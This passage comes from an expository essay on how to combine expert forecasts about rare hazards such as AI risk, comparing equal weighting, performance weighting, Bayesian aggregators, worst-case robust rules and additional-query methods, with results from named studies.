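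Researchers call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) gives two common explanations: there may be too little past data to learn good weights, and past events may differ fundamentally from future ones, as in geopolitical forecasting. Both apply in an extreme form to AI hazards, since there is no data from past AI catastrophes.

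However, these studies are only indirect evidence about a decision maker's judgement. Kang and Elliott tested weights calculated from short records, which pick up accidental patterns. Ranking experts by who has seen the confidential test results avoids that error but may introduce others, such as too much respect for seniority or for people who share the decision maker's views. Neither study measured how often people make those mistakes.

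Unequal weights can work when forecasters have long track records. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, analysed a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community, with thousands of participants and hundreds of questions. After each year, the organisers picked the most accurate 2% as superforecasters, who were individually by far the most accurate group. Listening only to them is a very unequal weighting, but it was based on a year of scored answers rather than a guess beforehand about who would be good.

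### One Bayesian method failed and another succeeded

Kallen and Cooke compared the copula method, which multiplies the experts' distributions and adjusts for dependence, with averages of those distributions. They used the panels of nuclear safety experts and property investment managers discussed earlier.

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated source would miss by at least as much by chance, so a score near zero is bad. The information score rises as the distributions become narrower. Cooke's Classical model set the performance weights in the table using the same questions they are scored on, which gave it an advantage.

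| Panel and score | Copula method | Equal weights | Performance weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safety, calibration | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Nuclear safety, information | 2.53 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| Property, calibration | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Property, information | 1.38 | 0.21 | 0.86 |

The copula method gave much narrower distributions than equal weights did, but they were badly calibrated. The combined score multiplies a score for calibration by a score for narrowness. On the property panel, the copula method's combined score was slightly higher than that of equal weights (0.028 against 0.025) because its distributions were so narrow. On the nuclear panel, it scored far lower than equal weights.

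Wilson and colleagues got the opposite result with their hierarchical model, the one that gave much wider ranges than the individual dam experts did. They applied it to 45 studies from the TU Delft database, which cover subjects from volcanoes to banking and include more than 7,000 expert distributions. To keep the test simple, they didn't group the experts, and they measured performance by the log score.

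The model had a higher log score than equal weights in most of the studies. From these results, Wilson and colleagues estimated a 0.999 probability that its average score is really higher. The probability was 0.9999 against a randomly chosen expert, but only 0.66 against the Classical model, whose weights they set without using the question being tested. These probabilities don't measure how large the differences are.

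Neither Bayesian method used anyone's opinion of the experts. Kallen and Cooke calculated one average correlation per panel from the calibration questions and used it for every pair of experts. In the 45-study comparison, Wilson and colleagues treated all the experts in a study alike. So the 0.999 supports a rule that gives experts equal influence but combines their reports differently from the plain mean, and it isn't evidence that a decision maker can rank experts.

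The two methods differ most in how they treat the experts' stated ranges. Suppose two experts estimate a rate. One centres the estimate on log-odds of −5 and the other on −3, and both state a standard deviation of 1. An equal-weight mixture and a product of the two distributions are both centred on −4, or 1.8%. The mixture's 90% range runs from 0.19% to 15%, because it includes the disagreement between the experts. The product's 90% range runs from 0.57% to 5.5%, because multiplying treats the two reports as independent measurements with correctly stated errors. A true rate of 10% would fall within the mixture's range but outside the product's.

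A copula widens the product of the experts' distributions to allow for dependence between experts, but Kallen and Cooke applied it without first correcting the experts' overconfidence. The nuclear experts also often erred on the same side of the truth, and multiplying their distributions cannot move the result to the other side.

Multiplying the experts' distributions also weights the experts unequally without the decision maker noticing, because whoever states the narrower range gets more influence. An expert who claims a standard deviation of 0.5 gets four times the weight of a colleague who claims 1. If the first expert is merely more overconfident, they should get less weight than the colleague.

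The hierarchical model averages the experts in a more complicated way. Wilson and colleagues note that its variance doesn't shrink to zero as the number of experts grows, which protects it from the false precision that hurt the copula method. This improves its log score, which heavily penalises a distribution for putting almost no probability near the true value. Part of the contrast between the studies may also come from their size, since two panels chosen as illustrations are weaker evidence than 45.

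This explanation fits Save's finding, from the same database, that correcting the experts' biases helped more than modelling their dependence. Both the bias corrections and the Classical model's weights needed scored answers from the same experts.

### A Bayesian rule for one-off questions

Another successful rule needs no track record. Satopää (2022), in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, proposed a Bayesian aggregator that takes only the forecasters' probabilities and a common prior. Forecasters may disagree because they have different evidence or because their judgements are noisy, and the aggregator tries to separate the two so that the decision maker can add up the evidence and average out the noise. Differences in evidence can explain only a limited amount of disagreement, so the aggregator attributes the excess to noise.

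In the intelligence community's tournament, the aggregator's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) was around 20% lower than the plain mean's. Almost all of the improvement came from better calibration. The aggregator treats every forecaster alike, so the gain again came from a better way of combining equally trusted reports.

Satopää and colleagues later studied why some rules do better. They found that averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas Bayesian aggregators and prediction markets also make better use of the forecasters' information and reduce bias. The reduction in bias is surprising, because the one-off aggregator has no term for bias, and they say nobody can estimate bias on a one-off question without outcomes. The likely explanation is that averaging itself creates some bias. Noise pushes probabilities near 0 up and probabilities near 1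 down, because they have little room to move the other way, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. Correcting this distortion can't show whether a whole panel has exaggerated a hazard.

The tournament's forecasters hadn't stated their common prior, so Satopää and colleagues used 50%. For a rare hazard, that choice could move the combined forecast in the wrong direction. If experts started from 0.1% and their mean forecast is now 1%, their evidence raised their estimates, and combining separate pieces of evidence should give more than 1%. A rule that assumes they started from 50% treats the same forecasts as strong evidence of safety and gives less than 1%. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) include the base rate in the combined forecast. Their example is rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where everyone may agree that it rains on 10%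 of days.

### Guarding against the worst case

A decision maker who distrusts every assumption about the experts can look for a rule that does tolerably well whatever they are like. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) founded this line of work with *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. They consider rational experts who share a prior and see different evidence. The decision maker hears only the experts' final probabilities and doesn't know the prior or how their evidence is related (the information structure).

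They measure a rule by its regret, which is, in the situation where the rule does worst, the expected squared difference between its answer and the answer of someone who knows all the evidence and how it fits together.

With no limits on the information structure, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and a decision maker can guarantee 0.25 by ignoring the experts and always saying 50%. Suppose each of two experts sees a fair coin toss, and a system is dangerous only if the two coins differ. Both coins together would settle the question, but each expert says 50% whatever her coin shows. Their answers therefore give no information about whether the coins differ, and any rule based on them has a regret of at least 0.25.

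Regret falls if one expert knows everything the other knows and more, even if the decision maker can't tell who knows more. The plain mean does worst when one expert knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the truth and says 0% or 100%. The mean is then 25% or 75%, which is off by 25 percentage points and gives a regret of 0.0625. Arieli and colleagues found a rule that reduces the worst-case regret to 0.0225 by giving more influence to the more precise forecast, and proved that no rule can do better.

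Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, studied experts with independent evidence about a hidden condition that makes an event more or less likely. Their rule multiplies each expert's log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results. Its regret is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the plain mean, and no rule can get below 0.0234.

| What the decision maker assumes about two experts | Regret of the plain mean | Lowest regret achieved | Typical error at that regret |
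| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One knows everything the other knows | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 15 percentage points |
| Independent evidence about a hidden condition | 0.0625 | 0.0255 | 16 percentage points |
| Nothing | at least 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 percentage points |

The last column is the square root of the regret, and it shows why these guarantees offer little protection for rare hazards. If two experts both say 1%, Chen and colleagues' rule gives 0.46%. But if the experts started from 0.1% and each has separate evidence, the right answer is about 9%. The rule's answer is too low by a factor of 20, yet the squared error is only 0.008, well within what the guarantee allows. The difference between 0.5% and 9% is small in squared error, but it would lead a regulator with a limit of 1% to opposite decisions.

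Larger panels don't help a decision maker who doesn't know the experts' prior. Arieli and colleagues proved that with many experts whose evidence is independent and of the same kind, the lowest possible regret approaches 0.25 again, even though someone who knew the prior could combine the reports perfectly. The earlier example shows why. When five experts all said 10%, the right answer was close to 100% or close to zero depending on their prior, and adding experts moves those two answers further apart.

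Neyman and Roughgarden measured how much the prior helps in estimating a quantity in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They assumed, roughly, that each further expert's evidence adds less than the one before. They asked what share of the possible improvement on the prior a rule can guarantee, where 1 would mean using all the experts' evidence perfectly.

| Number of experts | One expert at random | Plain mean | Upper limit for any rule without the prior | Mean moved away from the prior |
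| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The plain mean is close to the best that anyone can guarantee without the prior. A decision maker who knows the prior can move the mean further from it and do better than any rule that ignores it. For a very large panel, the recommended estimate is about 1.7 times as far from the prior as the panel's mean is, so a prior of 10% and a mean of 15% give about 19%.

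This is the opposite of what the regulator did in the five-expert example, where the posterior lay between the prior and the panel's mean. Neyman and Roughgarden's experts make no mistakes but lack one another's evidence, so each has moved too little from the prior. The regulator's experts had mostly the same evidence and might all be wrong in the same direction, so their mean had probably moved too far. The right correction depends on whether the panel's main problem is that its members hold different evidence or that they share errors, and a worst-case rule that assumes flawless experts doesn't help to decide this.

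Kong and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, tested such rules on forecasts from human subjects. One rule, from Arieli and colleagues, uses the mean of the two reports as a guess at the prior and updates on both as independent evidence. In theory its worst-case regret is less than half that of the mean, but on the human forecasts its average loss was 0.0638, compared with 0.0627 for the mean. Kong and colleagues also tested rules designed for people who give too little weight to the base rate, and some of these did better with fallible forecasters than with perfect Bayesians. So even a rule that needs no information about individual experts can depend on the kinds of errors experts tend to make.

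### Asking a better question instead of ranking

In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) avoid the worst-case limits by asking experts for more than their estimates. Suppose a country usually has 10 serious AI incidents a year. Three experts have all seen evidence that raises the expected number by 4. Each also has private evidence, which changes the number by +2, +1 and −1 respectively. They report 16, 15 and 13, with a mean of 14.7.

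The decision maker now asks the first expert what she thinks the second will say. She doesn't know his private evidence and has no reason to expect it to point either way, so she says 14, the figure that the shared evidence supports. Subtracting 14 from each report leaves 2, 1 and −1, the contributions of the experts' private evidence. Adding these to 14 gives 16, which counts every piece of evidence once.

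This example has a single piece of shared evidence. Frongillo and colleagues show that one suitable question per expert is also enough when the overlaps are more complicated, although some of the questions require experts to reason about what others believe about others. If the decision maker can ask a panel of n experts only d questions, the best guarantee is a fraction d/n of the possible improvement.

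With this method, the decision maker doesn't need to know who is more reliable, but the experts do need to know how evidence is distributed among them. The method also can't remove a shared mistake. If all three had misread the common evidence and added 4 when they should have added 1, the first expert would still predict 14, and the answer would still be 3 too high.

Scored forecasts make another kind of guarantee possible. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) uses the whole pattern of the experts' forecasts and proves that, if every expert is perfectly calibrated, its benchmark is at least as good as following the best single expert chosen in hindsight. The guarantee weakens as calibration gets worse, and for a hazard that has never occurred, nobody can check how close the experts are to perfect calibration.

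### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tests subjective judgements of reliability on rare, unscored hazards. Kang and Elliott used economic forecasts, and the TU Delft studies used quantities with known answers. The intelligence tournament covered one-off events, but its questions stayed open for at most 180 days. Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, which is harmless for ordinary questions but would erase most of the disagreement about a large outbreak. The tests on AI judges come closer to the problem of shared error, but they also rely on known answers.

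Researchers could test this directly on questions whose answers will eventually become known. Before a panel reports, decision makers would write down the bias and spread they expect from each expert. The researchers would later compare the resulting posteriors with the plain mean and with a Bayesian model that treats the experts alike. The comparison with the Bayesian model is needed because a subjective model could beat the plain mean just by giving wider ranges, even if its ranking of the experts was worthless.

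The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues used suggests what such a test might find. Superforecasters predicted that 16% of novices with AI would succeed, and virologists predicted 40%. Many decision makers would have trusted the virologists more on a question about laboratory work. Giving the virologists the 0.69 weight from the earlier example, on the log-odds scale, produces an estimate of 31%. Equal weights give 26%, and giving the superforecasters the 0.69 weight instead gives 22%. The actual rate was 5.2%, so even favouring the more accurate group produced an estimate about four times the actual rate. A decision maker who expected both groups to overestimate novices, and so subtracted one unit of log-odds from the equal-weights estimate, would have reached 12%.
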